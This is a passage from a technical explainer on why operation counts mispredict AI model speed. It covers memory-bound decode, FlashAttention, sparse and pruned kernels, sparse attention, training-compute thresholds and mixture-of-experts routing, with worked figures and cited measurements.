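During prefill, the GPU reads each parameter from memory once and uses it for every token of the prompt. At 16 bits, the arithmetic intensity in FLOP per byte roughly equals the number of tokens in the prompt. On an H200, a prompt of more than about 206 tokens is therefore compute-bound.

The 30-billion-parameter model needs about 120 TFLOP to process a prompt of 2,000 tokens, which takes at least 121 milliseconds. The hardware can read the parameters during that time, because reading them once takes 12.5 milliseconds. Generating 2,000 tokens for one user requires the same number of operations in the parameter matrices, but the hardware has to read the parameters once for each token, which takes at least 25 seconds.

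Even for prefill, the operation count is a useful guide to speed only when the attention software is efficient. In H200 measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B took 96 milliseconds to process eight prompts of 2,048 tokens with a fused attention kernel, and 304 milliseconds without one. The model has about 1.2 billion parameters, so the 2N rule puts this work at about 40 TFLOP, or 41 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. That is a little under half of the measured time with the fused kernel, but less than a seventh of the time without it.

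In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prefill as similar to training, which also processes many tokens in parallel. Operation counts should therefore predict training time much better than decode time.

### Convolutions with fewer operations but the same traffic

If memory traffic limits speed, removing operations without reducing the number of bytes moved should save little time. Depthwise convolution, the step of a separable convolution that filters each channel separately, is a good test of this.

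An ordinary 3 × 3 layer with 32 input and output channels and an image of 112 × 112 positions takes 116 million MACs. The depthwise version takes 3.6 million. Both read 32 channels and write 32 channels, which comes to 1.6 MB per image at 16 bits per value, and the filters add less than 20 KB. For a batch of 256 images, an H200 needs at least 86 microseconds for this memory traffic. The arithmetic takes 60 microseconds for the ordinary layer and 2 for the depthwise one. Because the memory traffic takes longer than the arithmetic in both cases, the two layers have the same minimum running time, even though the ordinary layer has 32 times as many MACs.

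The mixing layer that follows reads and writes the image again. Together, the two layers perform one-seventh as many multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) as the ordinary layer, but they cause twice as much memory traffic unless the software fuses the two steps.

Depthwise convolutions can save more time in wider layers. The intensity of an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution grows with the number of channels, from about 140 FLOP per byte with 32 channels to over 1,000 with 256, which is enough to make it compute-bound on an H200. The intensity of the depthwise version stays at about 4.5 regardless of the number of channels. In a blog post on inference speed, Tian gives 2.346 for a depthwise convolution with 32-bit numbers, about half as much because each number takes twice the space.

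Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026), in *Beyond MACs*, measured the effect on small test networks. The depthwise networks had twice as many layers and more channels, but still far fewer MACs. One pair compares as follows:

| | Ordinary | Depthwise |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 463 million | 42 million |
| GPU throughput, batches of 200 | 12,722 images/s | 10,526 images/s |
| GPU latency, one image | 0.78 ms | 0.24 ms |
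| Jetson TX2 latency (embedded GPU) | 1.83 ms | 3.55 ms |
| iPhone 13 latency | 0.63 ms | 0.53 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 5 latency | 12.58 ms | 17.71 ms |

With a single image on the GPU, the depthwise network was more than three times as fast, a much smaller gain than the elevenfold reduction in MACs. It was only slightly faster on the phone and was slower in the other three tests.

*Accelerating Depthwise Separable Convolutions on Ultra-Low-Power Devices* (2024) measures the two steps separately. In its example on the low-power GAP8 chip, the depthwise step performed 12.3% of the operations but took 59.9% of the time, so each of its operations took about eleven times as long as one in the mixing step.

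### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, by contrast, performs more operations than a standard implementation of attention but takes less time. For a text of N tokens, attention produces an N × N table of scores. The softmax function turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the values. A standard implementation writes the table to memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result to memory, and reads that result back for the averaging.

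*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by splitting the table into blocks and finishing all the steps for each block in the processor's fast on-chip memory. On an A100, this memory has a bandwidth of about 19 TB/s, compared with 1.5–2 TB/s for the main memory, but it holds only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processing units.

The softmax makes this difficult because it divides each entry by a sum over its whole row, and a block contains only part of the row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row, and rescales the earlier results whenever a new block changes the maximum or sum. The final answer matches the standard method's. Training uses the table again to calculate how to change the parameters. The algorithm recalculates the table block by block instead of storing it, which adds operations.

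Dao and colleagues reported these figures for the attention step of GPT-2 medium on an A100, including both passes of training:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 GFLOP | 75.2 GFLOP |
| Memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Operations rose by 13%, but running time fell by more than 80%. In a second experiment, larger blocks reduced both memory traffic and running time up to a block size of 256, beyond which other factors, such as arithmetic, limited the speed. Since the algorithm was otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that memory traffic caused the slowness.

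FlashAttention helps less in decode, where a new token needs only one row of the table. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, switching from PyTorch's default attention to FlashAttention-2 slowed decode on an H100 from 17 to 24 milliseconds per token.

On newer chips, other parts of the processor have become the limit. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues point out in *FlashAttention-4* that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation doubled the speed of the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, while other units sped up less, including the one that calculates the exponentials in the softmax. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) estimates that for one block of 256 by 128 scores, the matrix products and the exponentials each take 2,048 clock cycles. The block contains 32,768 exponentials and about 16.8 million FLOP of matrix arithmetic,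 so one exponential takes as long as 512 ordinary operations. A count that assigns each exponential one FLOP therefore misses about half of the work in this block. By overlapping the two kinds of work, *FlashAttention-4* reaches up to 1,605 TFLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak.

### Arithmetic has outpaced memory

Memory traffic has become a tighter limit because arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted growth rates to the specifications of 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, memory bandwidth about every 3.4 years, and memory size about every 3.3 years. For the best chip of each year, the doubling times were 1.32 years for arithmetic and 2.68 years for bandwidth.

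At the growth rates for all 102 chips, arithmetic becomes about 127 times faster in ten years and memory about 8 times faster, so the balance point rises roughly 17-fold. A memory-bound program such as single-user decode can run at most about 8 times faster, despite the 127-fold increase in the chip's rated speed.

These are long-run averages of theoretical peaks, and progress wasn't smooth. Much of the growth in 16-bit arithmetic came from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017. Individual products can also reverse the trend. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but 1.4 times the bandwidth, which lowered the balance point from about 295 to 206 FLOP per byte. The H200 is considerably faster for decode, but a rating based only on peak operations would treat the two chips as equal.

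Adding bandwidth is expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the price per unit of bandwidth for high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre GPUs, rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. For ordinary DDR4 memory, it fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

### Lower precision and speculative decoding

Engineers can speed up decode by storing each parameter in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. At 4 bits, the 30-billion-parameter model occupies 15 GB, and an H200 can read it in about 3.1 milliseconds instead of 12.5. The operation count stays the same. If the chip still does the arithmetic at 16 bits, the balance point falls from 206 sequences to about 52, again ignoring the cache.

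How much of this gain a system achieves depends on its kernels, because they have to unpack the 4-bit numbers before multiplying. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* tested three ways of running Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits on an L4. At 16 bits, each token took 62.3 milliseconds. The fastest 4-bit version, with kernels tuned for that generation of chip, took 17.4 milliseconds, close to the expected fourfold gain. The other two took 45.2 and 59.4 milliseconds.

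Speculative decoding keeps the precision the same but lets the model check several tokens each time it reads its parameters. A process that needs less computation, often a smaller model, proposes the next few tokens. The large model then processes all the proposed tokens in one pass and keeps those that agree with its own predictions. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model processes five tokens per pass and produces three usable ones on average. The pass takes 300 GFLOP, or 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic, while reading the parameters still takes 12.5 milliseconds. Each usable token then requires 100 GFLOP instead of 60, but the time per usable token falls to about 4.2 milliseconds, plus the time spent proposing tokens.

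Guesses for one text also share its KV cache, while different users' sequences have separate caches. In the *WaveFront Decoding* analysis, cache traffic stays the same however many tokens share a cache, but grows in proportion to the batch size when each token has its own. Speculative decoding can therefore help even at long contexts. It helps least when large batches of short texts have already made a server compute-bound, because rejected guesses then take arithmetic time that other users need.

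### What the bound leaves out

The roofline gives a minimum time, whose accuracy depends on the estimate of memory traffic. Williams and colleagues say that the roofline accounts for caches, the small memories that keep recently used data near the arithmetic units, because it counts only the traffic between the caches and main memory. Pencil-and-paper estimates are usually cruder. The convolution example assumes that each image is read from main memory and written back exactly once per layer. The true traffic is lower if an image is still in the cache when the next layer needs it, and higher if the image doesn't fit and the kernel has to fetch parts of it repeatedly.

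The bound also leaves out launch overhead, which can exceed both of its terms in small models. It assumes that the chip reaches its rated speeds, but on an Intel processor that Tian describes, the measured memory bandwidth was 74 GB/s, about 77% of the rated 96 GB/s.

When a model runs on several chips, they must exchange intermediate results, which takes additional time. Splitting the 30-billion-parameter model across two H200s halves the minimum reading time to 6.25 milliseconds. In a common arrangement, the chips exchange results twice per layer, or 120 times per token. For a single user, each exchange involves only about 13 KB. The NVIDIA link between the chips, rated at 900 GB/s, could carry that in a small fraction of a microsecond. The delay in starting each transfer matters much more. If it were 10 microseconds, the exchanges would add 1.2 milliseconds per token. Ma and Patterson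 therefore argue that link latency matters more than bandwidth for decode.

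## Sparse models and the kernels that run them

Engineers can reduce a trained model's operation count by pruning it, which means setting some of its parameters to zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a program can skip those multiplications. A model with half its parameters at zero needs about half as many operations, but its running time may halve, stay the same or rise. Chips read memory in long stretches and multiply numbers in blocks, so an isolated zero saves neither reading nor arithmetic unless the software does extra work to skip it.

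### Patterns of zeros

In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix. A simple way to produce it is to remove the parameters with the smallest absolute values. Block sparsity removes whole rectangles, such as 32 × 32 parameters, and leaves the rest of the matrix dense. The 2:4 pattern requires at least two zeros, in any positions, in every group of four consecutive parameters. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) presented this pattern together with the hardware in NVIDIA's A100 that can skip the zeros. Sparse attention skips some of the comparisons between tokens instead of removing parameters, and the software often decides which comparisons to skip while the model is running.

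Patterns that suit the hardware usually reduce accuracy more. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares pruning methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before pruning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had a perplexity of 5.47. With the better of two methods, removing half of the parameters raised it to 6.88 when the zeros could fall anywhere and to 11.3 when they followed the 2:4 pattern. Removing 70% anywhere raised it to 68.8, which makes the model practically useless.

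Retraining after pruning recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *Flash-LLM*, Xia, Zheng and colleagues (2023) removed 80% of the parameters of OPT-30B and retrained it. Accuracy fell only from 85.55% to 84.11%. But retraining a large model is expensive, so most pruned language models have a sparsity of around 50%. At that level, it is hard to make a sparse kernel faster than a dense one.

### What a sparse kernel has to do

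A dense kernel can calculate where every number is in memory. A sparse kernel has to look it up. A common storage format, compressed sparse row, keeps a list of the non-zero values, a list of their column numbers, and a list of the places where each row begins. The kernel that Gale, Zaharia and colleagues (2020) describe in *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* multiplies such a matrix by a dense one as follows:

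1. It finds the start and length of a row.
2. It loads a group of values and their column numbers.
3. For each column number, it fetches the matching numbers from the dense matrix.
4. It multiplies, adds the results to a running total, and repeats until the row ends.

The column numbers add memory traffic, and the fetches can waste bandwidth. A GPU reads memory in 128-byte transactions (Macko and Boža, 2025, *MACKO*). If a kernel needs only one 2-byte number from a transaction, it wastes the other 126 bytes.

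Uneven rows also slow the kernel. If one row has 100 non-zero values and its neighbour has 500, the threads that handle the short row finish early and sit idle. Gale and colleagues tested this on a V100 with an 8,192 by 2,048 matrix in which 75% of the parameters were zero. As they made the rows more uneven, throughput fell to 47.5% of its level with equal rows. Sorting the rows by length, so that similar rows ran together and the longest started first, brought it back to 96.5%.

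Sparse kernels often lose the most speed because they can't use the GPU's tensor cores. Xia and colleagues explain that a single tensor-core instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block and can't leave out individual elements. A kernel that skips scattered zeros one by one has to use the GPU's ordinary cores, which on an A100 are 16 times slower for this work.

### The break-even condition

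Suppose a dense kernel needs F operations and performs them at speed S<sub>dense</sub>. A sparse kernel keeps a fraction k of the operations and performs those at speed S<sub>sparse</sub>. The times are F ÷ S<sub>dense</sub> and kF ÷ S<sub>sparse</sub>, so the sparse kernel is faster only if

k < S<sub>sparse</sub> ÷ S<sub>dense</sub>.

The speed-up is (S<sub>sparse</sub> ÷ S<sub>dense</sub>) ÷ k, where S is the rate at which each kernel performs operations and k is the fraction of operations that remain. If the dense kernel achieves 600 TFLOP/s and the sparse one 150 TFLOP/s, the ratio of their rates is 0.25. Removing half of the operations then doubles the running time, removing 75% leaves it unchanged, and removing 90% makes the program 2.5 times as fast.

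On a V100, with 128 inputs and 32-bit numbers, Gale and colleagues' kernel took the same time as the dense kernel when 71% of the parameters were removed. It did only 29% of the operations in that time, so it performed them at 29% of the dense kernel's rate. NVIDIA's own sparse library, cuSPARSE, didn't match the dense kernel until about 98% of the parameters were removed.

The dense kernel in that test couldn't use tensor cores either, because the V100's tensor cores work only on 16-bit numbers. The condition is harder to meet when the dense kernel can use them. If both kernels ran at the A100's peak rates, the ratio would be 1/16, and pruning would have to remove about 94% of the operations to break even. Xia and colleagues put the actual figure for Gale's kernel at 86% in language-model inference, probably because dense kernels run far below their peak during decode. In their measurements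 of OPT-66B with a batch of eight, the dense kernel used only 5% of the tensor cores' capacity.

When memory traffic limits speed, a sparse format saves time only if the fraction of bytes it keeps is smaller than the sparse kernel's achieved bandwidth divided by the dense kernel's.

### Removing half of the 30-billion model

Suppose an engineer sets half of the 30-billion-parameter model's parameters to zero. The operation count falls from 60 to 30 GFLOP per token. In decode, the minimum time depends on the size of the stored model, including the positions of the non-zero values. Macko and Boža give formulas for several formats, which lead to these figures for an H200:

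| Storage | Size | Minimum time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 60 GB | 12.5 ms |
| Values and 32-bit column numbers | 90 GB | 18.8 ms |
| Values and 16-bit column numbers | 60 GB | 12.5 ms |
| Values and 4-bit distances | 37.5 GB | 7.8 ms |
| Values and a one-bit mask | 33.75 GB | 7.0 ms |

The mask uses one bit per original parameter to mark whether it is zero. The 15 billion remaining values take 30 GB and the mask takes 3.75 GB, so decode can run at most 1.8 times as fast, going from 80 to 142 tokens per second for a single user. The 2:4 format takes the same space, because every four parameters need two 16-bit values and two 2-bit positions, or 36 bits instead of 64. Storing the positions as 16-bit column numbers instead would use all the space that pruning freed.

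In prefill, where arithmetic sets the minimum time, the 2:4 pattern lets the tensor cores skip half of the multiplications. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, this lowers the minimum from 121 milliseconds to about 61. Scattered zeros may save no time. If the H200's ordinary cores are also 16 times slower than its tensor cores, they would take nearly a second to perform the remaining 60 TFLOP. Putting the zeros back and performing all 120 TFLOP on the tensor cores would take 121 milliseconds plus unpacking time.

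### Measured gains from pruning

Mishra and colleagues found that the A100 came close to the full twofold speed-up when multiplying large matrices of 8-bit numbers. The speed-up was smaller for smaller matrices because multiplying them involves fewer operations per byte.

Pruning speeds up a whole model less than it speeds up the pruned layers, because the other layers still take time. Gale and colleagues removed 90% of the parameters in most of the mixing layers of MobileNetV1, an image network, and ran it on a V100 one image at a time. The pruned network was only 21–24% faster than a dense network of the same accuracy. They had to widen it to recover lost accuracy, and its depthwise convolutions, which they didn't prune, became a bottleneck.

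For decode, the best recent kernels come fairly close to the memory bound. Macko and Boža's format stores the distance from each non-zero value to the next in 4 bits, and adds an extra zero wherever a gap is too long. On an RTX 4090, with a matrix of 36,864 by 12,288 and a single input, their kernel ran faster than the dense one once 25% of the parameters were zero. At 50%, where the format allows a speed-up of at most 1.6 times, the kernel was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast across three consumer GPUs, and Llama2-7B ran 1.5 times as fast.

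Results on data-centre GPUs have been less favourable. These GPUs have faster memory, so unpacking the positions can take longer than reading them. Lu and colleagues timed four earlier kernels for scattered zeros on an H100, using a matrix of about 66,000 by 16,000 and a batch of 32. At 50% sparsity, all four were slower than NVIDIA's dense library. Lu and colleagues didn't test Macko and Boža's kernel, which handles one input at a time, so this doesn't contradict the RTX 4090 result.

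Their own kernel rearranges the matrix so that the tensor cores can process almost all of it. It first takes the values that already fit the 2:4 pattern, then moves the surplus ones, about 18% of the non-zero values, into unused slots elsewhere. This leaves less than 1% for the ordinary cores. The rearrangement made the kernel faster than the dense library for batches of 16 and 32, but it was slower for the large matrix products of prefill. On OPT-30B with a batch of 16, it produced 26% more tokens per second than SpInfer, an earlier sparse system.

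Even the 2:4 pattern can slow a model down if the kernel doesn't suit the task. *SparseDecoding* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied the pattern to Llama-3.1-8B on an A100. With existing kernels for the sparse tensor cores, prefill ran 1.31 to 1.46 times as fast as in the dense model, but decode ran at 85–87% of the dense model's speed. Those kernels are designed to multiply two large matrices, whereas decode for a single user multiplies a matrix by one column of numbers.

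Wang and colleagues wrote a separate decode kernel that finds the non-zero values with a one-bit mask. In a 2:4 matrix, every 32 bits of the mask mark exactly 16 values, so all the rows take the same number of steps and no thread waits for another. With this kernel, decode ran up to 1.48 times as fast as in the dense model. The two kernels perform the same useful operations, so the operation count can't be the reason one was slower than the dense model and the other was faster.

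*Flash-LLM* shows that pruning can save time without skipping any multiplications. Its kernel reads the compressed matrix from memory, puts the zeros back in on-chip memory, and multiplies the full matrix on the tensor cores. The extra arithmetic adds little time because the tensor cores would otherwise be idle while data loads. On average, the kernel was 2.9 times as fast as Gale's, which skips the zeros. The compressed matrix is about as large as the dense one at 50% sparsity and about 40% as large at 80%.

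### Sparse attention

Sparse attention can skip a much larger share of the work than pruning, but the choice of which comparisons to skip has to suit the hardware. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* (2026) distinguishes the comparisons a method keeps from the tiles the kernel processes. Suppose a kernel works on tiles of 64 × 64 comparisons and a method keeps 1% of all comparisons, scattered at random. Each tile contains about 41 of them, so the kernel must process nearly every tile and saves almost no work.

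Sharing keys and values between heads causes a similar problem in decode. In the 30-billion-parameter model, five heads share each set. If each head chooses its own 10% of the earlier tokens and the choices don't overlap, attention performs 90% fewer operations but still reads half the cache. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids this by making all the heads that share a set choose the same tokens. The heads also choose tokens in contiguous blocks, which GPUs can read and multiply efficiently.

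For each new token, DeepSeek's method reads one summary for every 16 earlier tokens, the 16 most relevant blocks of 64 tokens, and the latest 512 tokens. With a context of 65,536 tokens, this comes to 4,096 + 1,024 + 512 = 5,632 entries, and full attention reads 11.6 times as many. DeepSeek's figure of 11.6 for the decoding speed-up is this ratio rather than a measured speed-up. Its researchers did time attention in training on A100s. At the same context length, their method ran 9.0 times as fast as a FlashAttention-2 kernel written in the same programming language in the forward pass, and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass.

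The benefit to a whole model depends on the batch size. At 32,000 tokens, the method reads about a ninth as much of the cache. For one user of the 30-billion-parameter model, the minimum time per token would fall only from 14.5 to 12.7 milliseconds, because most of the traffic comes from reading the parameters. With eight users, it would fall from 29 to 14 milliseconds.

Skipping blocks can also turn a compute-bound kernel into a memory-bound one. *WaveAlign* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four sparse attention methods for video generation on an H100. If time fell in proportion to operations, a method that kept 28.3% of the blocks would be 3.5 times as fast. Across the four methods and two video models, operation counts overstated the speed-up by 9% to 26%. These errors are much smaller than most of those for pruned models, because these methods skip whole blocks and can still use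 the tensor cores.

Dai and colleagues traced the remaining gap to the cache that all the GPU's processing units share. In dense attention, units working at the same time use the same keys and values, so one read from main memory can serve many of them. In sparse attention, they use different blocks of keys and values, and the share of requests served from the cache fell from 47% to between 15% and 22%. When Dai and colleagues reordered the work so that units using similar blocks ran together, the kernels became up to 1.25 times as fast. The reordering didn't change the operations, so the speedup is good evidence that memory traffic had caused the gap.

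A high sparsity figure can also overstate the reduction in operations. Yuan, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *BLASST*, describe a method that calculates all the attention scores and then skips the remaining work for blocks whose scores are too low to matter. In prefill, it skips the softmax and the averaging of the values. In decode, it also avoids reading the values, but it still reads all the keys. If the part it can skip takes half of the time, skipping a share s of the blocks gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ (1 − s/2), which can never exceed 2. This simple estimate comes close to the measurements on an H200:

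| Stage | Blocks skipped | Estimated speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 64,000 tokens | 49.2% | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Prefill, 64,000 tokens | 71.0% | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Prefill, 64,000 tokens | 92.0% | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Decode, 16,000 tokens | 43.7% | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Decode, 16,000 tokens | 70.5% | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Decode, 16,000 tokens | 87.5% | 1.78 | 1.56 |

These figures cover only the attention kernel. For the whole model, let α be the share of the original time spent in attention, r the speed-up of the attention kernel, and ω any added time, such as for choosing the blocks, as a share of the original total. The overall speed-up is then

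1 ÷ (1 − α(1 − 1/r) + ω).

*Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* uses this to show that the model runs faster only if α(1 − 1/r) exceeds ω. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, attention took 86% of the time needed to generate a long video. Making attention three times as fast, with 2% added time, would make the whole process 2.2 times as fast. If attention took 30% of the time and became 1.5 times as fast, the whole process would be only 1.1 times as fast. The *BLASST* team measured about the same overall speed-up when serving a language model with prompts averaging 10,000 tokens.

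### Should skipped operations count?

A rule that uses operation counts has to specify whether multiplications by zero count. For thresholds on training compute, this matters only if the model is sparse during training. Pruning a finished model without retraining it doesn't change the number of operations used to train it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting only operations on non-zero parameters. It is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position. Under its recommendation, N in the formula 6ND is the number of non-zero parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The study applies the same principle to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. By this count, if half of the 30-billion-parameter model's parameters were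 zero throughout training, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 111 trillion tokens instead of 56 trillion.

A regulator can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, their peak rate, the training time and the utilisation. For 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues advise using the corresponding peak rate. The utilisation must then follow the same convention. If an H200 performs 400 TFLOP/s of non-zero operations, it runs at about 40% of its dense rating of 989 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's sparse rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s includes the skipped multiplications. With those included, the chip performs 800 TFLOP/s, which is also about 40% of the rating. Multiplying 1,979 TFLOP/s by 40% therefore gives twice the rate of non-zero operations.

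The number of non-zero operations can also differ from the number the chips perform. Mishra and colleagues recommend training a dense model, pruning it to the 2:4 pattern, and then repeating the whole training run with the zeros fixed. The first run takes 6ND. By Erben and colleagues' rule, the second takes 3ND, but the hardware may not be able to skip that much. Training uses three matrix products, which normally take 2ND each. The forward product can skip half its multiplications. The product that passes the error back uses the parameter matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros then no longer line up with the order in which the tensor cores read them. The third product, which calculates the changes to the parameters, doesn't involve the parameter matrix. The second run takes 5ND if only the forward product skips zeros, or 6ND if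 the software treats the zeros as ordinary numbers.

For the 30-billion model with 30 trillion tokens in each run, the totals are:

| Operations counted in the second run | Total for both runs |
|---|---|
| Non-zero parameters only | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All except those skipped in the forward product | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All, including multiplications by zero | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the last total exceeds the European Union's threshold. For models trained at very low precision, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed. Under that principle, counting only non-zero parameters in this example would be correct only if the hardware can skip every zero.

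Counting only non-zero parameters has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on the software. Two developers who train the same sparse model on the same data get the same count, even if one uses kernels that multiply all the zeros. But developers have to record how many parameters were zero at each stage of training, because some methods introduce zeros gradually.

A count that excludes zeros may also understate what a sparse model can do. Gale and colleagues cite research in which a larger sparse model was more accurate than a dense one that used the same amount of computation. This is a reason to be cautious about excluding zeros if a threshold is meant to identify capable models. The error is at most a factor of two for the 2:4 pattern, but it could reach a factor of ten for a model that trains with 90% of its parameters at zero.

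## Gating, routing and computation that depends on the input

A pruned model skips the same parameters for every input. A model can also use a small computation, called a gate, to select which parts to run for each input. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, the gate assigns each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. With early exit, a token stops partway through the model if the prediction at that point is confident enough. With layer skipping, a token bypasses individual layers. All three methods reduce the operations per token, often by a large factor, but how much time they save depends on which parts of the model the other tokens in the batch use.

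### Active and total parameters

The 2N rule still works for an MoE model if N counts only the active parameters, which are those the model uses for one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3 out of 671 billion, so processing a token takes about 74 GFLOP. Training takes about 250 GFLOP per token according to the paper, compared with 394 for a dense model of 72 billion parameters.

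The ratio of total to active parameters has risen across DeepSeek's models. It was 11 for DeepSeek-V2 and 18 for DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the blog post *The Big Picture* lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, a ratio of 33.

A server has to store every expert, because any token may be routed to any of them. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would occupy about 1,340 GB. It would take ten H200s to hold, even though it does only as much arithmetic per token as a 37-billion-parameter model.

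### One token's path through a layer

When the experts are spread over several chips, a token goes through five steps, which *Fine-grained Computation-Communication Overlap via Tile-level Signaling and Scheduling for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out:

1. Routing: the router, a small matrix, produces one score per expert, and the software picks the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 out of 256 and also sends every token to one shared expert.
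2. Dispatch: the software sends the token to the chips that hold its experts, where it joins other tokens assigned to the same expert.
3. Expert computation: each expert multiplies its group of tokens by its own parameter matrices.
4. Combine: the chips return the results to the chip that the token came from.
5. Weighted sum: that chip multiplies each result by a weight based on the router's score and adds them up.

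Almost all of the operations are in the third step, running the experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picks 6 of 384 experts for each token. Based on the model's dimensions, the router needs about 2 million MACs per token in each layer, and the six experts need 212 million. Grouping the tokens and sending them to the experts takes no MACs.

The running time looks very different. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, timed this model's MoE layer on eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. With DeepSeek's open-source libraries for communication and expert arithmetic, and not counting the router, they measured:

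| Tokens per GPU | Dispatch | Experts | Combine | Share spent on exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 µs | 26 µs | 27 µs | 65% |
| 16 | 22 µs | 69 µs | 31 µs | 44% |
| 128 | 26 µs | 169 µs | 41 µs | 28% |
| 1,024 | 73 µs | 216 µs | 121 µs | 47% |
| 4,096 | 240 µs | 612 µs | 430 µs | 52% |

Going from one token per GPU to 128 multiplies the operation count by 128 and the total time by about three. The exchange takes the largest share of the time at the two ends of the table. With few tokens it consists mostly of fixed delays, and with thousands the links between the chips take time to carry the data.

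### Experts with different numbers of tokens

Experts rarely receive equal numbers of tokens, which is awkward for GPU libraries that multiply many matrices at once only if they all have the same shape. Early MoE software gave each expert a fixed number of places:

places per expert = (tokens ÷ experts) × capacity factor.

The software gave every expert the same number of places, dropped any tokens that didn't fit, and filled empty places with padding. Suppose a router sends 1,024 tokens to 64 experts, one expert per token, and the most popular expert gets 48. The average is 16, so avoiding dropped tokens requires a capacity factor of 3, which gives every expert room for three times the average. The chip then processes 3,072 rows (64 × 48) to do 1,024 rows of useful work.

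In *MegaBlocks*, Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) found that avoiding dropped tokens more than doubled the operations in the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers of a small test model. They wrote block-sparse kernels that accept token groups of different sizes, and training ran up to 40% faster than with Tutel, a leading MoE library at the time.

Current systems use grouped kernels, which process all of a chip's experts in one launch. In the B300 test, each GPU held 48 experts, and each expert needs at least two matrix products, so launching each product separately would require at least 96 launches. At 4.5 microseconds per launch, 96 launches would take about 430 microseconds, while the experts took only 169 microseconds with 128 tokens per GPU.

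A kernel that handles uneven groups can still be slow during decoding. *MoRE* (2026) traced slow decoding to a kernel in the ScatterMoE library that loops over every expert number between the lowest and highest in its block of tokens. When a few tokens were spread over a large pool of experts, the loop went through many experts that had no tokens to process. With a different dispatch method, models with 6 to 12 times as many experts had decoding times within 3% of those of ordinary MoE models with the same active FLOP.

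### Reading experts that serve few tokens

During decode, memory traffic usually limits the speed of an MoE layer, as it does for a dense one. Reading an expert's weights takes the same time whether one token uses them or fifty do, so the layer's run time depends on how many different experts the batch uses.

Take a layer with 256 experts, of which each token uses 8, or 3%. If tokens choose evenly and independently, the chance that a given token misses a given expert is 1 − 8/256. A batch of B tokens therefore uses, on average,

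256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^B) experts.

For 32 tokens, this comes to about 163 experts, or 64% of them. The router makes 256 choices for the 32 tokens, so each expert in use processes an average of 1.6 tokens. In a dense layer, all 32 tokens would use every parameter the chip reads. An H200 needs about 206 tokens per expert to become compute-bound at 16 bits, which would take a batch of about 6,600 tokens. *XShare* (2026) reports that real batches of 32 tokens use 62% of the experts and batches of 64 use 95%.

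Qwen3-30B-A3B has about as many parameters in total as the dense 30-billion-parameter model, but only about 3 billion of them are active. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give its dimensions: 48 layers with 128 experts each, of which a token uses 8. One expert occupies 9.4 MB at 16 bits. With even routing, an H200 needs at least this long to read the experts for one decode step:

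| Tokens in the batch | Experts used per layer | Data read | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.6 GB | 0.75 ms |
| 16 | 82 | 37 GB | 7.8 ms |
| 64 | 126 | 57 GB | 11.9 ms |

The dense model takes at least 12.5 milliseconds in every row. According to the operation count, the MoE model should be about ten times as fast at any batch size. A tenfold speedup is plausible for a single user, even after adding the attention layers, which the table omits. With 64 users, the advantage nearly disappears. It returns in prefill and training, where each expert processes enough tokens that arithmetic limits the speed.

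Oncescu and colleagues found that the time per layer on an H100 rose almost linearly with the number of experts in use. With at most 16 tokens in a batch, the model used 48.8 experts per layer on average, well below the 82 in the table. The batches weren't always full, and tokens from similar texts tend to be routed to the same experts.
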